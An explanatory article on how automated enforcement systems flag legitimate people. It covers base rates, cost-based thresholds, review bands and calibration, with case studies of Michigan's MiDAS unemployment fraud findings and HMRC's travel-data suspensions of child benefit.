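# How AI Policy Enforcers Handle Legitimate Users Who Look Like Violators

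## Why rule enforcement by proxy catches legitimate people

Governments, banks and online platforms use automated systems to enforce their rules on more people than staff could check by hand. Because these systems can rarely observe a violation directly, such as a false tax claim or the use of a stolen card, they look for a proxy, an observable sign that usually goes with the violation, and act when they find it. Some are machine-learning models, which learn from past cases which signs matter and how much. Others use simple data matching, comparing two databases and flagging the people whose records disagree.

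Suppose a council gives a tax discount to people who live alone. It cannot observe who lives at each address, so it looks for a second adult's name registered there. That name usually belongs to a second resident, but sometimes it belongs to a grown-up son who moved out and never told his bank. His mother is then an atypical legitimate user, a person who follows the rules but shows signs more common among violators. If the council takes away her discount, she is a false positive, a legitimate person whom the system treats as a violator.

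The steps between the name on the register and the lost discount are much the same everywhere. A model combines a signal, here the second name, with other signals into a score meant to rise with the chance of a violation. (Data matching often has only two scores, match and mismatch.) If the score passes a threshold set by the operator, the system stops a payment, closes an account, deletes a post or refuses a request. The person then gets a notice, which may not give the reason, and can usually appeal. The system may also escalate the case, which means sending it to a further check or a human reviewer. The timing of this matters a good deal, because if it happens after the penalty, the mother pays full tax while she waits.

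### Most flags can be wrong when violations are rare

Two easily confused rates measure how often such a system flags the wrong people. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate cases that the system flags. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged cases that are legitimate. The first can be tiny while the second is large, depending on the base rate, which is the share of violators among everyone the system checks.

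A hypothetical platform has 1,000,000 users, of whom 0.5% are violators. Its system catches 95% of the violators and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

| | Violators | Legitimate users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,750 | 9,950 | 14,700 |
| Not flagged | 250 | 985,050 | 985,300 |
| Total | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |

The false positive rate is 1%, so the platform can truthfully say that it leaves 99% of honest users alone. But 9,950 of the 14,700 flags fall on honest users, a false discovery rate of about 68%. The base-rate fallacy is to overlook this and assume that anyone flagged by a good detector is probably guilty.

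Even if the system caught every violator, the false discovery rate would fall only from 68% to 67%. For 95% of flags to be correct, the platform would have to cut its false positive rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 4,000. Axelsson (1999) similarly argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false alarm rate limits the performance of software that detects computer break-ins. Ignoring the alarms would make the detector useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise between acting on every signal and acting on none.

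The 68% is invented, but Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) describes a real system that came close to it. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) used an algorithm to pick out "high risk" housing benefit claims for review, and Big Brother Watch, a privacy campaign group, obtained the department's data. In the pilot, two out of three of the claims reviewed were paid at the wrong amount. Over three years of real use it was one in three, so about two thirds of the people reviewed were receiving the right money. The share who had cheated may be even lower than one in three, because a wrong amount can also come from an honest mistake. The figures don't explain the fall since the pilot, but a lower base rate among the claims checked would be enough to produce it, which is a good reason not to assume a pilot's success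 rate will hold for a whole population.

### An average can hide a group

The 1% in the example is an average over 995,000 legitimate people, who may not share the risk equally. Suppose that 2% of them, or 19,900 people, have unusual records and face a false positive rate of 15%. They receive 2,985 wrong flags, which is 30% of the total. The overall rate is still 1% if the rate for the other legitimate people is about 0.7%. If violations are as common in the small group as elsewhere, about 97% of its flagged members are legitimate, compared with 60% of flagged people outside it. A reviewer who has learned from ordinary cases that two in five flags are correct will greatly overestimate how often flags are correct in the small group.

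The National Physical Laboratory measured a gap of this kind in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), its evaluation of the software British police use to search custody photographs. The software compares a picture of an unknown person with the database, gives each comparison a similarity score, and returns the faces that score above a threshold. The laboratory ran 3,914 searches with photographs of volunteers who were not in a test database of about 180,000 images, so every face returned was a false positive. It ran another 3,513 searches for people who were in the database.

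| Threshold | Correct person found | False positives, all searches | Searches on Black women | Searches on White women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

At 0.80, the overall rate is 2.7%, but almost nobody faces a rate close to that. It is 0.04% for White subjects and 9.9% for Black women. Only 60 Black women took part, so the 9.9% has a standard error of 2.6 points, but the difference is far too large to be chance. The people at risk are those in the database who resemble the person in the photograph, and most of them belong to that person's demographic group.

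A stricter threshold nearly removes the gap but gives police fewer leads. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reported from police documents that chiefs raised the threshold after learning of the bias in September 2024. The share of searches that gave a possible match dropped from 56% to 14%, forces complained of losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the change a month later. Some of the lost leads must have been correct and some false, but the proportion of each can't be worked out from the two percentages. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the tests, a trained operator and then an investigating officer look at every possible match before anyone acts on it, and the department has bought a replacement algorithm that can run without significant differences between groups. The human checks reduce the harm of a false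 match but don't affect who gets onto the list.

Common measures of fairness can conflict with one another, as Amsterdam found when it tried to build a fair welfare check. A system with the same error rates for every group may therefore be unfair by another measure.

### Setting the threshold from costs

How sure should a system be before it acts? The textbook answer depends only on what the two possible mistakes cost. Let *a* be the cost of acting against a legitimate person, *b* the cost of doing nothing about a violator, and *p* the probability that the case at hand is a violation. Correct decisions cost nothing. Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*a*. Doing nothing has an expected cost of *pb*. Acting is the cheaper choice when (1 − *p*)*a* < *pb*, which rearranges to

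*p* > *a*/(*a* + *b*).

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives the same derivation and credits it to the computer scientist Charles Elkan, whose *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* is the usual reference. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If wrongly acting is twice as bad as wrongly doing nothing, the threshold is 2/3, or about 0.67.

Only 32% of the platform's flagged users are violators, well below 0.67. Using the same harm values, punishing all 14,700 flagged users would do 995,000 units of harm to legitimate people, and the 250 violators the detector missed would add 12,500. With no system, the 5,000 violators would cause 250,000 units of harm. So if every flag leads straight to a penalty, a detector that catches 95% of violators and spares 99% of legitimate users results in about four times as much harm as having no detector.

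That calculation leaves out the option of checking first. In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier should abstain, meaning pass on an uncertain case instead of deciding it. This is called the reject option. Suppose that a review carries a loss of *r* and always finds the truth. Review is better than doing nothing when *r* < *pb*, or *p* > *r*/*b*, and better than acting at once when *r* < (1 − *p*)*a*, or *p* < 1 − *r*/*a*. With *a* = 100, *b* = 50 and *r* = 5, a band from 0.10 to 0.95 replaces the single threshold of 0.67. The system leaves people below the band alone, reviews those inside it, and acts against those above it. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the symmetric case, in which either mistake carries a loss of 1 and abstaining a loss of *c*, so the band runs from *c* to 1 − *c*.

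The band is surprisingly wide. Even when a case has an 85% chance of being a violation, review is the better choice, because it costs 5 while acting at once has an expected cost of 15. Reviewing all 14,700 flags on the platform would cost 73,500. Including the missed violators brings the total to 86,000, about a third of the cost of having no system. The band closes only when the review cost *r* reaches *ab*/(*a* + *b*), here about 33.

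Two of the inputs are doubtful, the assumption that reviewers are perfect and the value of *a*. If reviewers get one case in ten wrong in each direction, the band shrinks to roughly 0.27 to 0.89. Their actual accuracy has to come from the experiments on human review. An institution that counts only its own losses might set *a*, the cost of a wrongly closed account, at 10 to cover a few support calls. That would lower the single threshold from 0.67 to 0.17, because *a* would leave out the account holder's losses. The value of *a* can also differ from person to person. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* notes that when costs differ from case to case, each case needs its own threshold, and someone whose rent depends on a payment has a stronger claim to a high threshold than someone who would barely miss it.

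### Why scores are least reliable for unusual people

The formulas above assume that *p* is known, but a system has only a score. They work only if that score is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 70% of the cases scored 0.7 are really violations. According to the documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, the cost formula can be used directly only if the model is calibrated and the data are representative and large enough.

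Because violations are rare, developers often train a model on a set with as many violators as legitimate users, so that it sees enough of each. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) explains how to correct the threshold when the base rate in use differs from the one in training. Without that correction, the error can be large. On a platform where 0.5% of users are violators, a user who scores 0.9 on a model perfectly calibrated on half-and-half data has only about a 4% chance of being a violator.

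A correction of that sort shifts every score by the same rule, but atypical people's scores are off by different amounts. In *Beyond Confidence*, Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023) used training data to estimate how probable an input was under the category that fit it best, and treated less probable inputs as more atypical. Among predictions made with the same confidence, those for atypical inputs were less accurate, so the models were more overconfident about them. This held for image classifiers and for language models that classified text. The researchers also proved a version of this result for logistic regression, which adds up weighted signs and converts the sum into a probability. Under certain conditions, a logistic model fitted to a limited sample is overconfident even if the data truly come from such a model, and the overconfidence grows as cases get more atypical or training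 examples get fewer.

These were photographs and news items, not people under investigation, so the size and direction of the effect in an enforcement system are unknown. An overconfident model assigns too much confidence to its answer, whatever the answer is, so it may clear an unusual person with unearned confidence as easily as accuse one, though it is the accusations that lead to appeals. There is also reason to expect models to miss innocent explanations that are rare. *Call-Efficient ICD-10 Code Prediction via Supervised Candidate Generation and Selective LLM Invocation* (2026) tested a system that assigns diagnosis codes to medical records. Overall accuracy improved, but the system remained unreliable on rare categories and often put their cases in common ones. A fraud model trained on few honest explanations for a pattern and many dishonest ones could easily make the same mistake.

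Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, studied twelve language models on four datasets and looked for regions where confidence was systematically too high or too low. A model may look well calibrated overall only because these errors cancel out. In the 18 of 48 model-dataset combinations with the largest gaps, the worst region held 41% of the test cases on average. Such a region may not match any label an auditor would think to check, such as age or nationality. In several model families, calibration was more uneven in larger models, so using a bigger model won't necessarily help. Language models' own statements of confidence are even less reliable on unfamiliar topics. In *MSQA* (2026), a test of culturally specific questions, most models were right only 20 to 50% of the time even when they reported more than 90% confidence.

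Recalibration, which adjusts scores after training until they match observed frequencies, fixes part of this. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) proves that applying the cost-based threshold to a recalibrated score gives the best decisions possible from the score alone. The remaining loss, which the paper calls grouping loss, arises when people with different true probabilities share a score. Suppose half the people scored 0.70 have a true probability of 0.95 and the other half 0.45. The score is perfectly calibrated, and with a threshold of 0.67 the system acts on all of them. For the second half, the expected cost per person is 55, compared with 22.5 if the system left them alone. No threshold can separate the two halves because their scores are identical, so the system needs more information about them.

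The review band catches people the model misjudges only if the model's confidence in those cases is low. With the costs above, a legitimate-looking case with a true probability of 0.60 and an overconfident score of 0.96 skips review, which raises the expected cost from 5 to 40. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) recounts earlier work by Giorgio Fumera and colleagues showing that Chow's rule does badly when the probability estimates are far off. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that letting a model abstain when its confidence was low raised average accuracy but could widen the gaps between groups. For some groups, the model was less accurate on the cases it still decided than before, because higher confidence went with more mistakes on those groups.

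A second check can look at the case itself rather than the model's score. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes abstaining because a case is ambiguous from abstaining because it is novel, meaning too unlike the training data for the prediction to be reliable. A novelty check can run as a separate filter before the model gives any score. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used a milder method, trusting the model's confidence less as inputs became more unusual. This improved a skin-disease classifier's results for every skin tone without giving the model anyone's skin tone. It also worked better than recalibrating each skin-tone group separately, perhaps because some groups had too few images to recalibrate on.

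Sending unusual people to review also disadvantages them. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) analyses this under British equality law, using lending as one example. Applicants from groups that are sparsely represented in the data get uncertain predictions more often, so they wait longer and depend more on the individual loan officer than other equally creditworthy applicants do. The paper argues that this is a legal disadvantage in itself. It favours showing the officer the prediction with a warning, but says it is unclear whether this leads to better decisions. An institution could also create such uncertainty deliberately. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) demonstrates models made artificially uncertain about a chosen group, such as all women in a set of face images, which would let an operator turn people away in the name of caution.

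### Bad data, weak proxies and wrong rules

Every wrong flag puts a legitimate person above the threshold, but there are at least three kinds for the person who has to clear them. The council's discount shows how they differ.

The mother whose son never updated his address was flagged because the register wrongly lists him as living with her. She needs someone to correct the record, preferably at the source, because otherwise the same entry will get her flagged again next year or in another office's system.

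Her neighbour's son works on ships and has his post sent home. His registration is accurate, but it is a weak proxy because it doesn't mean that he lives there. There is no error to correct, so the neighbour needs a way to supply what the register leaves out, such as the son's contract. The council could ask for this quick extra proof, known as a step-up check, before it acts.

Suppose a third resident has a live-in carer, and the law lets people in that position keep the discount, but the council's software treats any second adult as disqualifying. The data and the proxy correctly show that a second adult lives there, but the rule in the software is wrong. More documents will not help this resident, and a reviewer who works from the same rule will uphold the penalty. Accuracy tests can also miss the error, because the council would test the software against its own past decisions, which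 followed the same mistaken rule.

The literature on abstention covers the first two kinds reasonably well. Hendrickx and colleagues list broken sensors among the causes of novel cases and missing features among the causes of ambiguous ones. The literature doesn't cover the third kind, because nothing in consistent examples would make a model uncertain about a wrong rule it learned from them.

The rule that applies can also depend on where a flag is sent. American platforms report suspected child abuse images to a national centre in the United States, which passes many of the reports to police abroad. According to heise online's *Sexual abuse*, Germany's federal police received about 205,000 such reports in 2024, and just over half concerned something criminal under German law. For the rest, the figures do not separate images that a platform's software misread from images that break an American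 rule but no German one, and better software would reduce only the misreadings.

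## Michigan's automated unemployment fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, a Michigan state computer system issued tens of thousands of findings of unemployment fraud. Bad data, a weak proxy and a wrong rule all contributed to these findings. American states pay unemployment benefits for a limited time to people who lose a job through no fault of their own. A worker who resigns usually can't claim, and one who earns money while claiming has to report it. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency couldn't observe why a job had ended or whether a claimant was lying, so it compared claimants' reports with employers' records and treated a mismatch as a sign of fraud.

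The agency named the system MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System). It replaced a 30-year-old mainframe, and according to Charette's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (2018), the agency also wanted to cut more than 400 workers, about a third of its staff. MiDAS ran on logic trees, which are chains of if-then rules, and used no machine learning. The agency supplied the rules, and a contractor, FAST Enterprises, coded them. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2020), a ruling in a lawsuit by five claimants, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described MiDAS as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence".

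### How a mismatch became a fraud finding

Many cases began with an employer's objection, typically that the worker had quit. Others began with a comparison of benefits and earnings. MiDAS had quarterly wage totals, but benefits are weekly, so it divided each total by 13 and treated the result as the worker's pay for every week of that quarter.

Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* (2020) describes Kevin Grifka, who earned $9,407.13 in early 2015, lost his job at the start of February and claimed benefits. Averaged over the quarter's 13 weeks, his wages came to $723.62 a week, and the agency accused him of earning that much while he was out of work. Such an accusation could be false even if the wage total was accurate. Anyone who loses or finds a job partway through a quarter will produce the same mismatch, and most unemployment claimants have just done one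 or the other.

MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire, with a deadline of 10 days online or 14 on paper. Because it also searched six years of old claims, many questionnaires went to people who had long since stopped claiming benefits. They had little reason to check an online benefits account, and the agency did not try to find current addresses for those it contacted by mail.

According to the partial dissent in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*, a 2023 appeal ruling in the same lawsuit, the form asked whether the claimant had intentionally given false information and why they had believed they were entitled to benefits. MiDAS ignored a "no" to the first question, and the result depended on the second, which had eight possible answers.

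| Claimant's response | Result |
|---|---|
| Needed the money | Fraud |
| Someone else filed the claim, or certified it | Fraud |
| Reported net pay instead of gross | Overpayment by mistake |
| Had not yet been paid when reporting | Overpayment by mistake |
| Did not understand how to report | Overpayment by mistake |
| Thought the employer would report | Overpayment by mistake |
| Other | Case left the automatic process |
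| No reply by the deadline | Fraud |

An honest person could easily choose the first answer, since people claim benefits because they need money. The form did not contain the word "fraud". It had room for a written explanation, but MiDAS disregarded the explanation unless the claimant had also chosen "Other".

After a fraud finding, MiDAS sent three separate letters that announced the finding, gave the reason for the overpayment and demanded the money. The claimant had 30 days to appeal before the agency could take tax refunds and wages. Patti Jo Cahoo, the first-named claimant in the lawsuit, had received $7,095 in disputed benefits. The maximum penalty of 400% added $28,380, so the agency demanded $35,475. It also charged interest of 1% a month, compounded daily, which adds about $1,232 to a $2,000 debt over four years.

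### One claimant's path to a seized tax refund

Michelle Davison, another of the five, applied for benefits in March 2014 and reported that her employer had laid her off. The employer objected that she had quit. She received benefits until July, and in October an agency employee opened a fraud investigation. The next day the agency sent the questionnaire to the Flint address she had given when she applied. She later testified that she had probably moved out by then.

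A second letter, declaring her ineligible, went to the same address two weeks later and came back as undeliverable. On 29 December Davison phoned the agency to unlock her online account and gave the agency a new address, but it didn't send the questionnaire again. On 15 January 2015 it issued a fraud finding and demanded that she repay $6,222 in benefits and pay a $740 penalty.

Davison said she learned of the finding only about 18 months later, when the federal tax authority diverted her 2015 refund to the agency. She filed a late appeal and won in May 2017. Her account is weakened by her vagueness about when she had moved and by the agency's logs, which show that someone often opened her online account before and after the finding. But the agency had never settled whether she quit or lost her job. According to the district court, the logic trees required a finding of fraud because she had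 not replied.

### Silence as evidence of guilt

Letting an agency decide without an answer can be defended, because otherwise anyone could block an investigation by ignoring the post. Courts also enter default judgments against people who don't respond to a lawsuit, and the agency's form warned that it would decide on "available information" if it received no reply. But that information was usually a mismatch, which can suggest an overpayment but can't establish that the claimant lied, so MiDAS treated the missing reply as proof of intent.

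How strongly a failure to respond suggests fraud depends on how often innocent people also fail to respond. Suppose 10% of the people who are sent a questionnaire have committed fraud, and 80% of them don't answer it, compared with 40% of the innocent. Fraudsters are then twice as likely not to answer, but only 18% of the people who don't answer are fraudsters. If the questionnaires go to old addresses and dormant accounts, so that guilty and innocent people miss them equally often, a failure to respond is no evidence of fraud, and the share of fraudsters among those who don't answer stays at 10%.

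Michigan sent people a questionnaire before imposing a penalty, but failure to answer led straight to the penalty. Federal investigators found that most of the automated fraud findings came about this way. Such a questionnaire resembles a step-up check, but it can protect people only if they receive it and if failure to answer leads to another attempt or a human decision.

### How many findings were wrong

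In 2016 the state reviewed part of the caseload, about 22,000 fully automated cases. Michigan Public's *State review* reported that 93% of the fraud findings examined were wrong, and most accounts of MiDAS still repeat this figure. Charette reports that a later, complete review found a lower error rate for automated cases and gave a separate rate for cases in which an employee had played some part.

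| Review | Cases | Wrong fraud findings |
|---|---|---|
| Partial, fully automated | About 22,000 | 93% |
| Full, fully automated | 40,195 | 85% |
| Full, some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |
| Full, all cases | 62,784 | About 70% |

The last row is a weighted average of the two above it, and it fits Undark's report that the agency eventually reversed about two thirds of its findings. The percentages are false discovery rates, so they don't show how likely an honest claimant was to be accused. Some of the 70% wrongly accused of fraud may still have owed money, because a claimant could have been overpaid by mistake.

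The cases in the partial review evidently had a higher error rate than the rest. If they were among the 40,195 and the review's results stood, about 75% of the remaining automated findings were wrong. The 93% rate therefore should not be applied to the whole caseload, but Kohl's *Automated Stategraft* (2024) applies it to more than 60,000 findings. That would make some 56,000 of them wrong, well above the 40,000 people Kohl counts as falsely accused. The 40,000 figure is roughly the total number of fully automated cases, including those where the finding was correct. The full review's percentages imply about 34,000 wrong findings in that group and another 10,000 among the cases with human involvement.

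In court, claimants' lawyers attributed the 93% figure to a 2015 report by Michigan's Auditor General, the state's independent auditor, and judges at first repeated this. In 2019 the lawyers conceded that the state had never produced such a report and that they had taken the number from news articles. The full review's 85% figure doesn't depend on that attribution.

The cases decided by the machine and those decided by people probably differed from the start, because the agency didn't assign them at random. Their error rates of 85% and 44% therefore don't show that human review halved the errors. Claimants who answered "Other" left the automatic process, while those who didn't answer received an automatic finding, so the automated group would contain more people who had never answered. Suppose that findings are wrong 90% of the time for claimants who didn't answer and 40% of the time for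 those who did, whether a person or the machine decides. If 90% of the automated cases and 8% of the others involve claimants who didn't answer, the error rates are exactly 85% and 44%, even though human review makes no difference.

"Human involvement" could also mean very little. Employees' names appear beside all but one of the relevant entries in Davison's file, but those employees were applying the same logic trees as the machine. In the case of Kristen Mendyk, another of the five, an agency witness credited the fraud findings to an examiner, although according to the log, the system issued and closed them within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. Even in the group with human involvement, more than two in five findings were wrong. People who exercised real judgement may have prevented many errors, but these figures can't isolate their effect, which experiments on human reviewers are better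 suited to measure.

### Notice, reasons and a fair hearing

The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids a state to take a person's property "without due process of law". In a case like this, the person should receive notice of the accusation, the reasons for it, a chance to answer before losing anything, and a decision from someone impartial. Courts decide how much process a situation requires with a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about disability benefits. It weighs three things:

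- the private interest at stake
- the risk of a wrongful loss under the current procedure, and how much another safeguard would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard

This is close to the comparison of harms used to set a threshold, and the law requires it to include the claimant's losses. It doesn't always favour the claimant. In *Mathews* the Court let the government stop payments before a full hearing, whereas in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) it had required a hearing before the government cut off welfare.

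In March 2021, in a second ruling titled *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan applied these principles to the questionnaire. The stakes for unemployed people were enormous, the form gave no basis for the agency's suspicion, and the agency gained little or nothing by leaving it out. Adding it would have meant editing a template. An older form had in fact warned claimants that their employer had supplied evidence of an overpayment and that the agency might find fraud. CSG Government Solutions, a consultancy advising the agency, had recommended making the fraud inquiry clearer still, but the new form dropped the facts altogether. (The same consultancy had recommended averaging wages, and the agency took that advice.)

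Reasons for a fraud finding are of little use unless someone tests them at a hearing. Undark describes the case of Carmelita Colvin, who received a demand for more than $13,000 after her employer reported that she had quit a cleaning job. At a hearing in late 2019, the employer admitted relying on second-hand accounts from two other workers, and a judge dismissed the charge early in 2020, after nearly six years. In the meantime, a sheriff's office had turned Colvin down for a job because of the fraud charge and the debt. A phone call to the employer in 2014 might have exposed the hearsay, which better record matching would not have caught.

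The Auditor General found that about 90% of more than 260,000 calls to the agency in one month of 2014 went unanswered. According to the 2023 dissent, claimants arrived at appeal hearings without the information behind their fraud finding, because MiDAS was inaccessible and there were no paper copies. The dissent also says that the agency sent judges its reasons privately and took some judges who objected off fraud cases. No jury had ruled on these points, and at that stage the judges in the lawsuit had to read disputed facts in the claimants' favour.

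The agency's finances are another reason to doubt its impartiality. The fund that received penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, Michigan Public reported, and legislators used $10 million of it to help balance the state budget. The state collected money from people it had wrongly accused, though that doesn't prove that anyone wanted false findings.

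The law professor Danielle Keats Citron had described the underlying problem in a 2008 article, *Technological Due Process*. Citron argues that automation can bypass two protections in administrative law. An agency owes a person notice and a hearing when it decides an individual case, and it usually has to publish a general rule and invite comment when it makes one. A program that decides cases by itself removes the official who would have listened, and the programmers who turn policy into code may create new rules that no one has debated. Dividing quarterly wages by 13 worked as such a rule, because it changed who looked guilty without changing the legal definition of fraud.

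Citron proposed that systems keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision, and that hearing officers explain any reliance on a computer's output. She also warned against automating decisions that call for discretion. Whether someone intended to deceive is a clear example, and the district court found that MiDAS had no programming that could determine this. An audit trail might not have protected Davison, since it would have accurately recorded that she had failed to reply, but it would have let a judge see that the finding had no other basis.

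### What the courts decided

*Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc.* was a federal case against individual officials and the contractors. The officials claimed qualified immunity, which protects them from damages unless they violated a right that was already clearly established. In 2019, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan let the due-process claim go ahead. The court had to assume that the allegations were true, including the 93% error rate, and on that basis the *Mathews* test favoured the claimants. Judge Clay, who wrote the court's opinion, rejected the officials' attempt to blame the software, writing that "MiDAS did not create itself". The court dismissed the claims of unequal treatment and unlawful seizure.

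By 2021 both sides had gathered evidence. The district court held that the questionnaires were inadequate and refused immunity to supervisors Sharon Moffett-Massey, the agency's former director, and Stephen Geskey, who had led its policy group. It dismissed the claims of Hyon Pak, who had received and answered the older, clearer forms, but left the other four claimants' claims for trial because it was unclear whether they had seen the new forms or been misled by them.

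The appeals court reversed the immunity decision in 2023, in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* The majority reasoned that none of the four had lost ongoing benefits. The state had taken their money months or years later, after sending notices and offering several levels of appeal, and no earlier case had clearly established that this was unlawful. The majority did not decide whether the forms were constitutional. The judges still thought it made no sense to let a computer program make findings about intent, or to average wages as MiDAS did. They were more receptive to the complaint that the agency had ignored returned mail, which earlier Supreme Court decisions support, but nobody had linked the two supervisors to that failure. Claims against the contractors were still pending.

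The majority and the dissent disagreed mainly about when a claimant loses something. The dissent placed the loss at the fraud finding, which made the vague questionnaire the claimant's only chance to respond beforehand. The majority placed it at the later seizure, and so counted the appeal rights as protection before the loss. Both views have difficulties, because a finding already imposes a debt and a disqualification, but an appeal filed before the deadline can still prevent collection. The right to appeal was, however, of little practical use to people who never saw the letters.

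A later date of loss helped defeat the claims against the supervisors in *Cahoo*, but it allowed most of *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, a state case against the agency itself, to proceed. Claimants had six months to begin such a case. In 2017 the Michigan Court of Appeals counted from the notices and dismissed the case as late. Michigan's Supreme Court reversed this in part in 2019. It counted from the seizure of property, which put two of the three named claimants within the time limit.

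The agency then argued that Michigan's constitution gave the claimants no right to damages. The Michigan Supreme Court disagreed 4–3 in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). It held that people can sue the state for money over a violation of their constitutional rights unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or another branch has already provided an adequate remedy. The ruling let the claim proceed before any trial on whether MiDAS had violated anyone's rights.

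### The state's defence and the settlement

Michigan had some reason to want better fraud detection. Carr, in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024), notes that auditors had found the agency may have been missing millions of dollars in overpayments and had failed to collect fraud penalties for more than three years. In court the state stressed that claimants had agreed to keep their addresses current and check their accounts, and that they could appeal. Judging by the logs, several had seen the notices. Mendyk and Khadija Cole, another of the five, had signed settlements admitting fraud, but the district court held that a procedure can be unfair even to someone who is guilty.

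Moffett-Massey argued in her defence that automated fraud decisions were new and that staff had found no federal rule against them. She switched off the automated decisions in August 2015, after employees reported findings of fraud over matters such as late filing. On the evidence before the district court, this was before the federal Department of Labor first wrote to her about the practice, in September. The department formally found in November that the system broke federal law. But Geskey testified that he had repeatedly advised against the fraud logic trees, and the agency had kept them.

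A separate federal lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, was settled in 2017. Under the settlement, the agency suspended collection and reviewed its findings. The agency later reported repaying $21 million. Michigan also banned fraud findings based solely on computer-detected mismatches and reduced the maximum penalty from 400% to 100%. Federal guidance issued in November 2023 requires human review in every state.

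*Bauserman* ended in January 2024, when a state court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, an average of roughly $6,700 each before any deductions. The money was in addition to earlier refunds and went to only a small fraction of the people falsely accused through MiDAS. The agency hired Deloitte to build a replacement system and planned to have it running by 2025.

Kohl, who has represented claimants, wrote in April 2024 that the agency still treated a MiDAS finding as final if the person had not appealed within 30 days, even if the letter had never arrived. It was still taking wages and tax refunds from some of these people, who could not get a hearing on whether they had committed fraud.

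## Britain's use of travel records to stop child benefit

In the summer and autumn of 2025, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), Britain's tax authority, stopped child benefit for 23,794 families because travel records suggested they had moved abroad. About 14,400 of them were entitled to the money. Like MiDAS in Michigan, the system used data matching and no machine learning, comparing HMRC's list of claimants with passenger records held by the Home Office, the interior ministry.

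Unlike MiDAS, the British system made no decisions by itself. HMRC told the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, that its staff suspended each payment by hand (*HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error*, 2026). Manual suspension gave families little protection, because the procedure called for suspension in every case that passed a few initial checks.

HMRC pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families, at £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each further child. Claimants generally have to live in the UK, but HMRC may have no contact with a family between the first claim for a newborn and the child's sixteenth birthday. A family that emigrates without telling HMRC can therefore keep receiving the benefit for years. HMRC estimates that fraud and error of all kinds cost £270 million a year, or 2% of what it spends on the benefit. It originally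 estimated the annual loss from people who had left the country at £10 million to £30 million.

### A departure with no recorded return

The government treated a recorded departure with no recorded return for at least 12 weeks as a sign of emigration. Britain doesn't collect border-control data on people leaving, so the Home Office relied mainly on the passenger details that airlines submit before a flight. It warned HMRC that these details could be used to start an enquiry but not to establish where someone lived.

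Airlines also submit details of passengers who never board. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data* reported that Sharna Vincent's family booked a trip to Portugal for October 2023 but stayed at home because of a serious illness. HMRC's letter came two years later. Another mother missed her flight because her child had an epileptic seizure at the departure gate.

For other families, the record of the outward flight was correct but was weak evidence that they had moved abroad. The system used only flight data, so anyone who flew out and came home by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel seemed never to have returned. People in Northern Ireland often fly home to Dublin, in the Republic of Ireland, and cross the land border by road, but the Home Office has no data from Dublin Airport. HMRC investigated 826 families in Northern Ireland and found 744, or 90%, eligible. The share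 elsewhere was about 60%, judging by figures HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), sent to Parliament's Treasury Committee.

HMRC ran a pilot in 2024 but did not notice this problem. Jonathan Athow, a senior official, said the pilot had probably covered only about 140 cases in Northern Ireland, which may have been too few to reveal it (Dunton, 2026, *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*). But if close to 90% of those families were eligible, 140 cases would have been plenty, provided someone had compared Northern Ireland with the rest of the country.

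HMRC applied the wrong rule to a smaller group of claimants. Some people keep their entitlement while living abroad, including government employees posted overseas and some people covered by the Withdrawal Agreement, the treaty on Britain's departure from the European Union. HMRC screened out government employees from the start, but did not add a check for people eligible under international agreements until 2026. The first rollout also flagged parents for absences that had ended before the child was born.

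### Three versions of the same check

HMRC has run the scheme in three forms. Comparing them helps show when to check other records and when to stop a payment, but only roughly, because HMRC changed several things at once.

| | Pilot, March–December 2024 | First rollout, August–October 2025 | Second rollout, from March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel data | Flights, previous 12 months | Flights, previous five years | Flights, ferries and Channel Tunnel |
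| Payroll check | Before contact | After suspension | Before contact |
| Payment stops | With the first letter | With the first letter | After a month without a reply |
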